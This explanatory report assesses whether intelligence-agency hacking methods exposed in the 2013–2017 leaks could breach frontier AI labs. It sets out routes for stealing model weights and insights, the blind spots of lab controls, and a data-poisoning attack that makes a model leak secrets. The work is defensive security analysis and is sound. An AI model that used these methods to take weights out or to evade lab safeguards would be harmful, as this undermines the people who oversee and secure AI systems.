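# Whether revealed Five Eyes capabilities could defeat frontier AI lab security

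## What did the leaks show, and what would it mean to defeat an AI lab's security?

The Five Eyes is an intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It grew out of British and American codebreaking in the Second World War and rests on an agreement those two countries signed in 1946 and later extended to the other three. Its five central agencies collect signals intelligence by intercepting communications and breaking into the systems that carry them. They are America's National Security Agency (NSA), Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), Canada's Communications Security Establishment, the Australian Signals Directorate and New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau.

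Leaks between 2013 and 2017 exposed many of the Five Eyes agencies' methods. The leaks do not directly show whether those methods would work against a frontier AI lab, which is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. The leaks predate the models that now make such companies interesting to spies, so any answer must be inferred from what the agencies did to other targets.

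### What leaked

The largest leak came from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor who in 2013 gave journalists classified documents from the NSA and its partners, mainly GCHQ. The documents consist of slides, internal newsletters, guidance notes and budget papers, and newspapers published only some of them. The Washington Post obtained the secret US intelligence budget from Snowden. Its account, carried by The Japan Times as *Secret documents detail U.S. war in cyberspace* (2013), reports that American agencies mounted 231 offensive cyber-operations in 2011. It also describes GENIE, a $652 million project that placed implants (hardware or software that secretly gives an outsider access) in foreign computers and routers. The budget projected that GENIE would control at least 85,000 implants by the end of 2013, up from about 21,200 in 2008.

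In December 2013 the German magazine Der Spiegel published an NSA product catalogue of about fifty pages, most of them from 2008 and 2009. It listed implants that one NSA division offered to colleagues, with a description and usually a price for each. Der Spiegel did not name its source, and Bruce Schneier, a security researcher who had worked with Snowden's files, suspected it came from a second leaker.

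Two further releases contained hacking tools or documents about them. From August 2016 an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted hacking software that researchers traced to the NSA. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began to publish Vault 7, a collection of internal CIA documents on hacking. The CIA is not a signals intelligence agency, so Vault 7 is evidence about American capability in general more than about the NSA. The American research organisation RAND cites the Post's reporting on the leak in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), its study of how to protect AI models from theft. According to that reporting, the CIA held zero-days (flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) for iPhones, Android phones, the main desktop operating systems, several makes of router and the common web browsers.

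### What the documents can prove

Working code is the best of this evidence because outsiders could run it. One of the Shadow Brokers' tools, EternalBlue, attacked the file-sharing feature of Windows. Within weeks of its release, other hackers had built it into the WannaCry ransomware, which by RAND's count infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. Those infections showed that EternalBlue worked, at least against machines whose owners had not installed Microsoft's fix.

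The catalogue is weaker evidence. An entry with a price is good evidence that engineers built a tool and offered it to operators, but it doesn't show how often anyone installed the tool or how often the target found it.

Budget papers have a different weakness. Officials wrote them to get money from Congress, and their counts of operations don't show how many succeeded. The Post also found in the same budget that GENIE's staff had made full use of only 8,448 of the 68,975 machines with active implants in 2011, so installing an implant evidently did not always mean getting something out of it.

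Slides need the most care, since they often promoted a programme to colleagues. The best-known example concerns PRISM, an NSA programme for obtaining data from American internet companies. One slide described collection directly from the companies' servers. The companies denied it, and in 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US government watchdog, reported that the government sends a company an identifier such as an email address, and the law compels the company to hand over the matching communications. A reader who took the slide literally would have mistaken this legally compelled disclosure for a break-in.

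Counting only exposed operations, however, underestimates how often advanced ones happen. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. But RAND also judges from the Snowden material that the NSA had a "mixed success rate" at planting deliberate weaknesses in widely used products and standards. One alleged case is the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, which cryptographers publicly flagged as suspicious in 2007, six years before the Snowden leaks.

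A leaked programme is usually good evidence that an agency had a method and thought it worth paying for. It is much weaker evidence of how often the method worked, and weaker still when the defender was expecting that agency.

### Four methods

Four of the leaked methods matter most for a company that keeps its valuable assets in data centres. Interdiction means intercepting equipment in transit, altering it, and sending it on to the buyer. Firmware persistence means keeping an implant in a component's low-level code, where it survives a reinstall of the operating system. Insider-adjacent targeting means reaching a protected system through people with partial or indirect access, such as administrators, contractors and suppliers. Backbone access means collecting traffic from the cables and links that carry data between networks and between data centres.

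### What a lab has that a state might want

The most obvious target is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them can run the model. RAND concentrated on weights because they are the product of costly computing power, training data and research. Its 2024 figures already look small, but they show how much more it costs to train a model than to run one. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words). A thief would also need to know the model's architecture, though the structure of the weights may reveal it. Frontier weights run to terabytes, and moving that much data tends to leave traces, which helps the defender.

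Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how for designing a model, cleaning its data, training it and making it run cheaply. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's earlier work to cover them. It reports that better algorithms alone have been increasing effective computing power roughly threefold a year. Unlike weights, insights have no single location. The same training recipe may exist in code, in an internal document and in the heads of the people who devised it, and some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

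Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of tuning a model on people's judgments of its answers. They say an adversary who had learned it before publication would have kept the advantage through every later generation of models. But an insight is only of much use to someone who has the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, or who can sell it to someone who does.

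Users' conversations are the closest thing in a lab to what signals intelligence agencies have always collected. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a design for facilities that could withstand attacks by the most advanced states, covers "inference data" (what goes into a running model and what comes out) as well as weights and algorithms. An agency that wants one person's chats doesn't need the weights, and strong protection for the weights may not extend to where the chats are.

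Finally, a state might want control over a model, meaning the ability to alter its behaviour or stop it running. Stopping it is cruder, and the lab would notice at once, while altering its behaviour is only worth doing if the lab does not notice.

### Three ways to lose

"Defeating" a lab's security can mean at least three things, and an agency that could manage one of them might fail at the others.

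An agency could defeat a lab's security by copying the model weights once. It would need one working path to the files and a way to move terabytes out, and it would have to stay hidden only until the transfer finished. A lab that found out a week later could fire people and rebuild servers, but it could not get the copy back. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Compared with other ways of defeating a lab's security, this one leaves defenders the least room for a lapse, but it is also the one that a cap on outgoing data does the most to prevent.

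An agency that wants to read a lab's research over a long period needs lasting access, because a single copy goes out of date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some innovations keep their advantage only for weeks, while others may stay valuable for years. Limits on outgoing data hardly hinder this kind of spying, because the volumes are tiny. The operation has to stay hidden for months, survive staff turnover, new laptops and software updates, and follow the interesting work as it moves between teams. A talkative researcher may be as useful to the agency as an implant. If the lab discovers the operation, the agency loses its access but keeps what it has already learned.

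Changing a system without detection is probably the hardest to do and the hardest to rule out. It requires write access as well as read access, plus enough understanding of the system to make a change that does what the agency wants and nothing else. The change must then survive the lab's testing, and perhaps the next round of training. If the lab discovers the change, it can undo it by restoring a clean copy, if it has one. Read access does sometimes lead to write access. RAND's study cites a 2010 Wired report that the hackers who had broken into Google were able to alter source code, although being able to edit code does not mean being able to do so undetected.

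The three can also support each other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe attackers who poison a model's training data so that the model later leaks the lab's insights. These attackers would be altering data in order to read the lab's information.

### RAND's two scales

Most of the literature on lab security uses two scales from RAND's 2024 study to rate the strength of attackers and defences. Operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) rates attacks by the people, time, money and infrastructure behind them. Security level (SL1 to SL5) rates defences, and each level should stop attacks with the same OC number.

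| Level | The attacker (OC) | Budget for one operation | The matching defence (SL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some security skill, working for several days with no existing infrastructure | Up to $1,000 | Likely stops amateurs and untargeted mass attacks |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks, own tools | Up to $10,000 | Likely stops most opportunistic professional attacks |
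| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, major attack infrastructure; also insiders with sensitive access | Up to $1 million | Likely stops criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, vast infrastructure and state resources | Up to $10 million | Likely stops most standard operations by leading cyber powers |
| 5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, years of work, state infrastructure and access built up over decades | Up to $1 billion | Could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by those powers |

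OC5 matters most for the Five Eyes. Its definition includes a thousand people and a billion dollars, which is ten times the people and a hundred times the money of OC4. It also includes state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications infrastructure.

In announcing the study, RAND (2024) gave the example that an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the specialised software that runs a lab's models, while the most capable state might have more than an 80 percent chance. These figures are pooled judgments from interviews and workshops, not measurements, and they assume a victim with ordinary SL1 defences. The experts agreed far more about weak attackers than about strong ones, and hardly at all about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could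 ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

RAND's wording in the table's last row reflects that doubt, changing from "can likely thwart" to "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" for SL5. In 2024 RAND called SL5 "currently not possible". Its SL5 benchmark includes eight independent layers of security, against two at SL3, and an isolated network for weights that are not in production use. Reaching SL5 would probably also require help from the national security community, which is a problem for a lab trying to protect itself from that community. The leading labs are reportedly well below SL5. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or just under SL3, relaying a Financial Times report that Reuters could not verify.

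RAND built both scales around theft, first of weights and then of insights, and largely left out the alteration of models. A lab can also be at different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that protects its weights to level 4 and its insights to level 2. A single SL number is therefore a fair guide to the risk of a one-time copy, a poorer guide to the risk of long-term reading, and little help in judging the risk of tampering.

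### Why the NSA and GCHQ belong in the top category

RAND does not publish a list of which agencies can run OC5 operations, so placing the Five Eyes agencies in that category is an inference from the leaks and older history. There is strong evidence that the NSA meets nearly every part of the definition. The Post reported that GENIE alone had a staff of 1,870. The growth in its implants shows that access accumulated year on year, and the leaked cable-tapping programmes show that the NSA could intercept communications infrastructure. The NSA has also been ahead of public knowledge. RAND gives the example of differential cryptanalysis, a technique for breaking ciphers. IBM had found it by 1974, when the NSA already knew of it, but academics did not make it public until the late 1980s.

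The leaked capabilities match OC5 least closely on budget. GENIE's whole $652 million budget is smaller than the ceiling for one OC5 operation, so the agency was not spending a billion dollars on each target. But it had already paid for much of what an attack needs, and RAND points out that a state with existing infrastructure pays far less for one more attack than it would starting from scratch.

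GCHQ is smaller than the NSA, and its placement depends more on the alliance. The Snowden documents describe GCHQ's own large-scale tapping of the fibre-optic cables that land in Britain, and they show it sharing tools and data with the NSA. GCHQ might struggle to mount an operation at the top of the range alone, but with American help the difference between the agencies matters much less.

However, OC5 describes individual operations, and most of what these agencies do falls below it. RAND reserves the category for the few operations that a top state cares about most, and expects such states to run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year. The 231 operations of 2011 look much more like OC4. A lab would face the full OC5 effort only if a government had made it one of its highest priorities.

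The scale may still understate the attacker's capabilities when an American lab faces the NSA or a British lab faces GCHQ. RAND mostly assumes a foreign state that has to steal the weights in secret. It adds that companies in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power in domestic operations will have a significantly harder time securing their weights than its analysis implies.

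## Do the leaks of 2013 to 2017 still describe what the agencies can do?

Most of the catalogue that Der Spiegel published is more than fifteen years old, and even the newest leaked material is nine years old. The agencies could have lost abilities since then, because targets learned from the leaks what to fix, or gained them, because the agencies kept their staff, budgets and suppliers. Evidence since 2017 suggests that most of the leaked tools no longer work, but that the agencies can still make or buy new ones and are probably better at it.

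### Why the leaks may overstate today's capability

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and it usually stops working once the software's maker fixes the flaw. EternalBlue lost most of its value this way, and security firms also learned from its release what traces to look for. When a tool is exposed, the agency loses more than the tool, because defenders can also find old break-ins.

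The same goes for much of the catalogue. Its implants targeted particular models of router, server and phone, few of which can still be running in a modern AI data centre. Technology companies also responded to the leaks by encrypting more of their traffic, including traffic between their own data centres.

This argument is strong for any single tool but much weaker for an agency that expects to lose tools and sets aside money to replace them, so the useful evidence is what emerged after the leaks.

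### An attack on a security company's phones

In June 2023 the Moscow-based security company Kaspersky announced that it had found spyware on dozens of its employees' iPhones, including those of senior managers. The spyware had been collecting microphone recordings, photos and location data for years, according to Axios' *Russia accuses U.S. of hacking thousands of iPhones* (2023). Kaspersky named the campaign Operation Triangulation.

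Three of its researchers, Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023), later described the attack. It began with an iMessage attachment, which the phone processed without showing its owner anything. The attackers then used four zero-days to take control of the device. Finally, they bypassed a hardware protection around the most sensitive parts of the phone's memory through a feature of Apple's chips that Apple's own firmware never used. The researchers found no mention of the feature in firmware or public source code and could not explain how the attackers knew about it. The researchers had already found more than thirty zero-days in real attacks, and they called this the most sophisticated attack chain they had ever seen.

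For a rough comparison, the leaked catalogue lists an iPhone implant called DROPOUTJEEP. Installing the first version required physical access to the phone, and remote installation was planned for later. If the NSA or a partner was behind Triangulation, the leaks badly understate what that agency could do to a phone a decade later.

The technical account is reliable, because Kaspersky published details that outsiders could check and Apple fixed the flaws, but who carried out the attack remains an open question. Larin and colleagues named no culprit. Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) blamed American intelligence and accused Apple of helping, but Axios noted that it gave no technical evidence of its own. Apple denied ever building a backdoor for any government, and the NSA declined to comment.

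Chinese state bodies have made similar accusations. In September 2022 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center accused the NSA of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, and in October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the agency of attacking the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time. The Chinese government gains from presenting the United States as the aggressor. The leaked tools are also public, so a resemblance to them proves little about who carried out an attack. The accusations are plausible, since foreign intelligence agencies normally target institutions like these, but they add little to what the leaks already made likely.

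### What happened to the tools afterwards

More evidence came in March 2026, when Google and the mobile security firm iVerify published analyses of an iPhone hacking kit that its developers called Coruna. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) lists 23 exploits forming five complete chains that together covered iPhone software released from September 2019 to December 2023. The code contained extensive comments in native English. Google first caught parts of the kit in February 2025, in use by a surveillance company's customer. A suspected Russian espionage group then used it against Ukrainians, and later a criminal group operating from China used it to steal cryptocurrency.

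Some of Coruna's exploits attacked the same flaws as Triangulation. Larin said in The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Kit Reuses 2023 Triangulation Exploit Code in Recent Mass Attacks* (2026) that this alone would not have linked the two, because the flaws were by then public and other people could have written their own code for them. But Kaspersky's *Coruna* (2026) compared the code. One of Coruna's exploits was an updated version of the one that had attacked Kaspersky employees' phones. Four others shared its underlying code, and the developers had written two of those after Kaspersky discovered Triangulation.

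This is the best public answer to the argument about burned tools. Whoever lost a very expensive set of exploits in 2023 apparently had replacements working against the current iPhone software by about the end of that year. It is less clear that the owner was a Western government. Google named no maker. Rocky Cole, iVerify's cofounder, thought an American origin was "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet", according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026). Comments in good English are weak evidence, and shared code may only mean two customers had the same supplier.

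Coruna also supports part of the opposite argument, since Google found that it did not work against the latest version of iOS. A kit that replaced it might still work against an up-to-date phone.

A criminal case in Washington is firmer proof that Five Eyes governments still buy such tools. Peter Williams, an Australian, was general manager of Trenchant, a company owned by the American defence contractor L3Harris. He pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing eight exploit components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker. Trenchant's software was meant only for the US government and select allies, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026). Williams acknowledged that he had harmed the US and Australian intelligence communities. Because these facts rest on a guilty plea, they are far better established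 than any claim about who built Coruna. But the public court records don't specify what the components attacked, so the case can't settle where Coruna came from.

The contracts in the Williams case also show how the trade deals with exploits that stop working. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that the buyer promised extra payments for as long as the code kept working, and in one case $10,000 a month for follow-on support. Sellers sometimes find a way round a patch and send customers an update. One contract was worth $2 million, though that was a Russian broker's price and not necessarily what Trenchant charged its own customers. An agency running an OC4 or OC5 operation could afford to lose an exploit at that price and buy another.

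### What usually gets intruders in

Zero-days may not be the main threat to a lab. The best first-hand evidence for this is a public talk that Rob Joyce, then head of the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, gave at the USENIX Enigma security conference in January 2016. Joyce had taken over the unit in April 2013, weeks before the first Snowden stories (Zetter 2016, *NSA Hacker Chief Explains How to Keep Him Out of Your System*), so he was describing how it worked after nearly three years of exposure.

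In *Disrupting Nation State Hackers*, Joyce (2016) set out to explain what most frustrates state hackers like him. He said "there are so many more vectors that are easier, less risky" than the zero-days many people assume states depend on. Government Technology reported two of his examples: spear phishing, which uses a message written to persuade a particular person to open a malicious attachment, and SQL injection, which exploits a badly written website to extract its database.

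Schneier on Security's *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense* lists the phases into which he divides an intrusion, and they fit this view. After reconnaissance and the first break-in, the intruders have to secure lasting access, install tools, move through the network, and collect and remove the data they want. A zero-day may help with the break-in, but the other phases depend largely on how the target runs its network.

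Much of Joyce's advice to defenders was ordinary too. He told them to know every device on their network, install updates, restrict administrators' accounts, divide the network into separate parts, and have somebody read the logs. Schneier found nothing surprising in the talk and wondered why the NSA had put Joyce on stage. As an official, Joyce had reasons to play down his agency's stock of secret flaws, and he is unlikely to have described its best methods in public.

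Even so, later cases support him. Trenchant kept its exploits on a network with no internet connection, but Williams, a trusted manager, copied them to a portable hard drive. Triangulation was one of the most sophisticated attacks known, yet Kaspersky caught it through routine monitoring of its office Wi-Fi, when staff noticed suspicious traffic from several iPhones.

Joyce was describing what his unit usually needed, though, not the most it could do. A zero-day is riskier partly because using it may expose it, so an agency has reason to save it for targets it can't breach any other way. A lab that followed all of his advice would remove the easy, low-risk ways in, but it would still face the harder, riskier ones if the agency cared enough to use them.

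### What AI models add

The NSA now has Mythos, a kind of tool that did not exist when the leaks appeared. Anthropic, a leading American AI lab, withheld the model from public release in 2026 because of its skill at finding and exploiting unknown flaws. TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* reports Anthropic's claims that Mythos can do this in every major operating system and web browser, and that it lets non-experts create sophisticated attacks.

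Most of what the public knows about the NSA's use of Mythos comes from unnamed people:

| Date (2026) | Report | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April | The NSA is using Mythos Preview, although the Pentagon calls Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Two sources speaking to Axios |
| June | About half a dozen Anthropic engineers work inside the NSA, helping it use Mythos for offensive operations | Two people familiar with the arrangement, speaking to the Financial Times |
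| August | The NSA uses Mythos experimentally, to test US military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones | Current and former officials speaking to the New York Times |

The April report is Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Canary (2026), a partisan British site, quotes the opening of the Financial Times story, and WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor the NSA had publicly confirmed the arrangement. According to Gizmodo's *It Sure Seems Like Pete Hegseth Is Losing His War Against Anthropic*, the newspaper could not establish whether the engineers were helping with live operations. The August account is more cautious, because testing whether a model can spot weaknesses in a Chinese network falls well short of breaking into it.

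Officials have publicly confirmed their general intentions. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. He did not say which models the agency already uses. Parts of the NSA had temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during an export dispute. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, the chief AI officer of US Cyber Command, described using models in both attack and defence in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). He said the command, which is the military's cyber operations force, would never release a tool without a human in control.

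AI could be as useful for analyzing stolen data as for breaking in. GENIE, the NSA's implant project, had far more implants than its staff fully used, probably because there were too few people to work on them. David Imbordino, the head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, described a similar problem in Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. "Volume has always been a problem," he said, and he expected AI to speed up analysis that now takes days or weeks. If he is right, the NSA could get much more intelligence from the same number of implants. Faster analysis would help with material such as a lab's internal messages, which are long, technical and mostly dull.

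Anthropic also gives Mythos to defenders through Project Glasswing, whose partners have found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to WinBuzzer. An agency that was secretly relying on one of those flaws loses it once the maker issues a fix. For attackers, models that do some of an expert's work should let a smaller team mount an OC4 operation. Outsiders don't know how much the NSA has already reduced the effort of an intrusion in this way.

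### What to treat as a lower bound

The named implants and exploits are out of date, and so is the description of unencrypted traffic between data centres. A lab would learn little about its present risk by checking its equipment against the 2008 catalogue.

The leaks should be treated as a lower bound on the agencies' current ability to break into ordinary, fully updated devices. The Williams case shows that the United States and its allies kept buying exploits, and Triangulation shows how good the best exploits had become, whoever wrote them. These attacks hit phones, while a lab keeps its weights on servers, so they are better evidence that an agency could read a researcher's messages than that it could copy a model. The leaks probably also understate how well the agencies can use what they collect, because AI eases the staff shortage that limited GENIE.

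It is harder to tell whether the leaks are still current on interdiction, cable access and the use of insiders. Neither Triangulation nor Coruna involved any of these methods, and Williams, though an insider, stole from the agencies' supplier rather than for the agencies. But the methods depend mainly on legal powers, geography and relationships, which a software update does not remove. It is reasonable to assume that the agencies can still use all three, though it is less certain how well they work against a target that has read the leaks.

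## How well are frontier AI labs defended against a state today?

The leading AI labs can probably stop most criminals but not a determined state. Anthropic admits this about itself, and the little public information about OpenAI suggests the same. It is harder to say how far their defenses fall short, because most of the evidence is ratings, company statements and accidents, and very little comes from tests against a strong attacker.

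### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that both companies were at or just below SL3. According to Daily Sabah, the report relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said the two companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (quoted in The Free Press Journal, 2026). Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the labs could do a lot more and that somebody should require them to. Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in securing its weights and that companies and governments needed to keep cooperating, which doesn't contradict Rosen's rating.

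In a May 2025 talk (Thiergart 2025, *Security*), Lisa Thiergart guessed that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American labs to be able to adopt SL5. If her guess and the December rating are both about right, the two leading labs gained at most one level in eighteen months.

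Rosen and Thiergart argue for stronger security, so they may be inclined to underrate the labs' defenses. Anthropic has the opposite incentive, so its admissions of weakness are better evidence.

### What Anthropic promises and what it leaves out

Anthropic grades its safeguards on its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASL), not RAND's. It first applied the ASL-3 measures in May 2025, as a precaution, when it launched Claude Opus 4. Anthropic described the security half of those measures as protecting model weights against non-state attackers, and expected that its first attempt would "almost certainly not be perfect".

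Anthropic was still working to the ASL-3 standard more than a year later. The security blog rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), examined in detail the appendix on weight security in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The protections cover criminal hackers, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that string together previously unknown flaws. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets that higher standard.

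It is unclear how much ASL-3's exclusion of states weakens its protection against them. The newsletter thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reads the exclusion as covering all state attackers and calls this "No good." But according to Joyce, state hackers mostly get in by means other than unknown flaws. A control that stops criminals from using stolen passwords also stops intelligence officers from doing so. ASL-3 should therefore block some state operations, even though Anthropic doesn't promise that it will.

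The exclusion of some insiders is more serious. Anthropic's policy, as revised in May 2025, promises to protect the weights from "basic" insiders but not from "sophisticated" ones, whom it defines as people who have lasting access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. An agency that wanted to copy the weights through an insider would look for someone in the second group.

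The ten controls Anthropic lists for its weights fall into six groups. The last two columns of the table are inferences from how such controls generally work, not statements by Anthropic.

| Control | What it makes harder | What it does little about |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing bandwidth | Copying terabytes of weights quickly or unnoticed | Theft of research notes or chats, which are tiny by comparison |
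| Two-person approval for access to weights | Theft by one disloyal or coerced employee | Two people working together, or someone who controls the approval system |
| Allowing only approved programs to run | Ordinary malware | Flaws in the approved programs, or code running beneath the operating system |
| Hardware security keys, authorised devices, hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts, and rejection of privileged operations from unapproved locations | Use of stolen passwords from somewhere else | An intruder already working through an authorised employee's device |
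| Network segmentation and limits on where cloud storage can sit | Spreading from an office laptop to the weights, and stray copies | Administrators whose job is to cross those boundaries |
| Central monitoring that looks for unusual activity | Staying hidden for months | Activity that looks like someone's normal work |

Joyce recommended much of this in 2016. It is harder to judge how well Anthropic runs these controls, because the company redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which six. The redactions are sensible, since the caveats would help attackers, but outsiders can't tell whether the bandwidth limit, for example, is strong or weak.

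In May 2024, RAND named seven security measures that labs should put first. They included keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, running insider threat programmes and hiring outsiders to attack the defences. RAND said that none was in wide use, though all were feasible within a year. Anthropic's ten controls cover several of the seven at least in part. Confidential computing, another of RAND's seven, keeps data encrypted in memory while a chip works on it. Anthropic doesn't list it, but may use it without saying so.

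### What the higher levels would add

RAND based its security levels on its estimates of what attackers can do. It listed 38 ways of getting at model weights, judged which categories of attacker could plausibly carry out each one, and placed the matching defence in the lowest security level whose attackers could do so. RAND found that eight of the 38 were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 attackers but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A lab can therefore fully meet the SL3 benchmark without any specific defence against those eight. Moving up to SL4 means defending against kinds of attack that SL3 does not cover.

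Each step also requires more redundancy. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four, and SL5 eight. If, for illustration, an attacker had an even chance of getting through each layer, it would get through two layers one time in four, four layers one time in 16, and eight layers one time in 256. These odds hold only if the layers fail separately. If one administrator's account or one supplier's software update can open several layers at once, a lab with eight nominal layers may effectively have two or three. A large agency with a lot of time would look for that kind of shared weakness.

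RAND's benchmarks for the higher security levels also call for hardware to cap outgoing data. An attacker who takes control of a machine that enforces the cap in software may be able to lift it, so the hardware cap is meant to hold even if the computer is compromised.

SL5 also calls for isolation, which conflicts with the labs' business of letting millions of people query a model over the internet. This conflict is probably a large part of why RAND thought SL5 was out of reach in 2024. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that there was "not a reliable way" to connect a system to the internet and know that nobody could extract its weights. He compared this with cryptography, where decades of trial and error have shown that a key can sign 100 million messages without leaking. Nobody has comparable experience with AI models,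 and researchers have already recovered parts of one OpenAI model by sending it queries. Thiergart listed it as an open question whether a model could serve users at all under SL5.

The other obstacles involve people. According to the AI Frontiers article, a standard government background check can take months or years, and by one measure nearly half of top AI researchers come from China. Thiergart considered American security clearances too slow for the industry, and thought that dividing up information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much. She also doubted that labs could persuade their engineers to move to the desert to work beside the data centres.

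Nevo thinks critics exaggerate this burden, because most work in a lab doesn't require reading the full weights of the best model and the strictest rules would therefore apply to small groups. That seems right for weights but is less convincing for algorithmic insights, which many more researchers need for their daily work. A lab could protect its weights with Nevo's version of SL5 and still have its research stolen by a patient agency.

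The first revision of an SL5 standard appeared in May 2026. It concentrates on work a lab has to start years ahead, such as building facilities, ordering hardware and developing the organisation to run them. The standard is meant to preserve the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, a little later than the Task Force's aim in 2025, which was to make SL5 possible within three years. Some of the requirements approximate security that only governments now have, and the standard acknowledges that governments may have to help. Because the plan only preserves the option, a lab could follow it exactly and still decide in 2029 that SL5 costs too much.

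Rosen told the Financial Times that better protection would mean cutting systems off from external networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting staff access. Gupta adds, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, that such steps could slow the development of models. A lab that takes them alone falls behind its competitors. The third version of Anthropic's policy on scaling up models safely, released in February 2026, recommends that the industry defend itself at RAND's SL4, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic does not claim to meet that level and has not committed to reaching it if competitors don't, perhaps because it fears falling behind.

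### How RAND arrived at its numbers

The levels are only as good as RAND's estimates of what attackers can do. RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and six were national security officials who specialised in information security. The rest were security professionals from industry, independent AI experts and specialists in insider threats. RAND asked them to score how feasible each of the 38 attack methods was for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). It then showed them draft scores, took corrections and held workshops where they could debate the scores in person. The published scores are roughly the middle of the experts' opinions, and most experts commented on only a minority of them.

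RAND's scores estimate only how likely a single operation was to carry out one attack successfully, in a way that brought the attacker closer to the weights. In RAND's published example, scores of 1 and 5 appear to correspond to chances of under 20 percent and over 80 percent.

A high score for OC5 attackers is not the chance that the NSA could steal a lab's weights, because a theft usually takes several successful steps and the leading labs are now well above the SL1 defences that the scores assume. Many of the scores would presumably be lower against Anthropic's ten controls, though RAND didn't estimate by how much.

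Other features of the method tend to make the scores understate the threat. Each score covers one operation, but a state can try again. An attack with a 10 percent chance of success has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, since a defender who catches the first will watch for the second, but a well-run agency may fail without the defender noticing. RAND also assumes that advanced states have methods nobody outside knows about, which it could not score. It points out that even American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft have suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

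The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, such as exploiting flaws and stealing passwords. Their opinions varied widely on supply chain attacks, physical access, human intelligence and unusual ways of reaching data or networks, including wiretaps. These categories include interdiction, insider-adjacent targeting and backbone access, so RAND's scale is least reliable on most of the methods that made the Five Eyes leaks remarkable.

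This helps to explain why RAND's experts were so divided over what it would take to stop an OC5 operation. They disagreed partly about what evidence to count. People who reason from published cases see states using phishing and unpatched software, which SL3 handles fairly well. People who have seen classified operations reason from different cases, which they can't share. The second group is likely to know more about the most capable attackers, but outsiders can't check its claims. The experts disagreed much less about insiders, and generally agreed that they were a significant risk. Anthropic's policy excludes the most dangerous insiders from its scope.

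### What has gone wrong at labs so far

Few breaches are public, and none of the cases below is known to involve a state breaking into a data centre and copying weights. RAND gives two examples of leaked frontier models, one from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. In both cases the company had already shared the files with outsiders and somebody passed them on, so the leaks provide little evidence of how well labs protect weights they don't share.

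The case closest to classic espionage came from inside Google, which many regard as a leader in security. Thiergart described an engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design, which he obtained without an exploit, using the access his job gave him.

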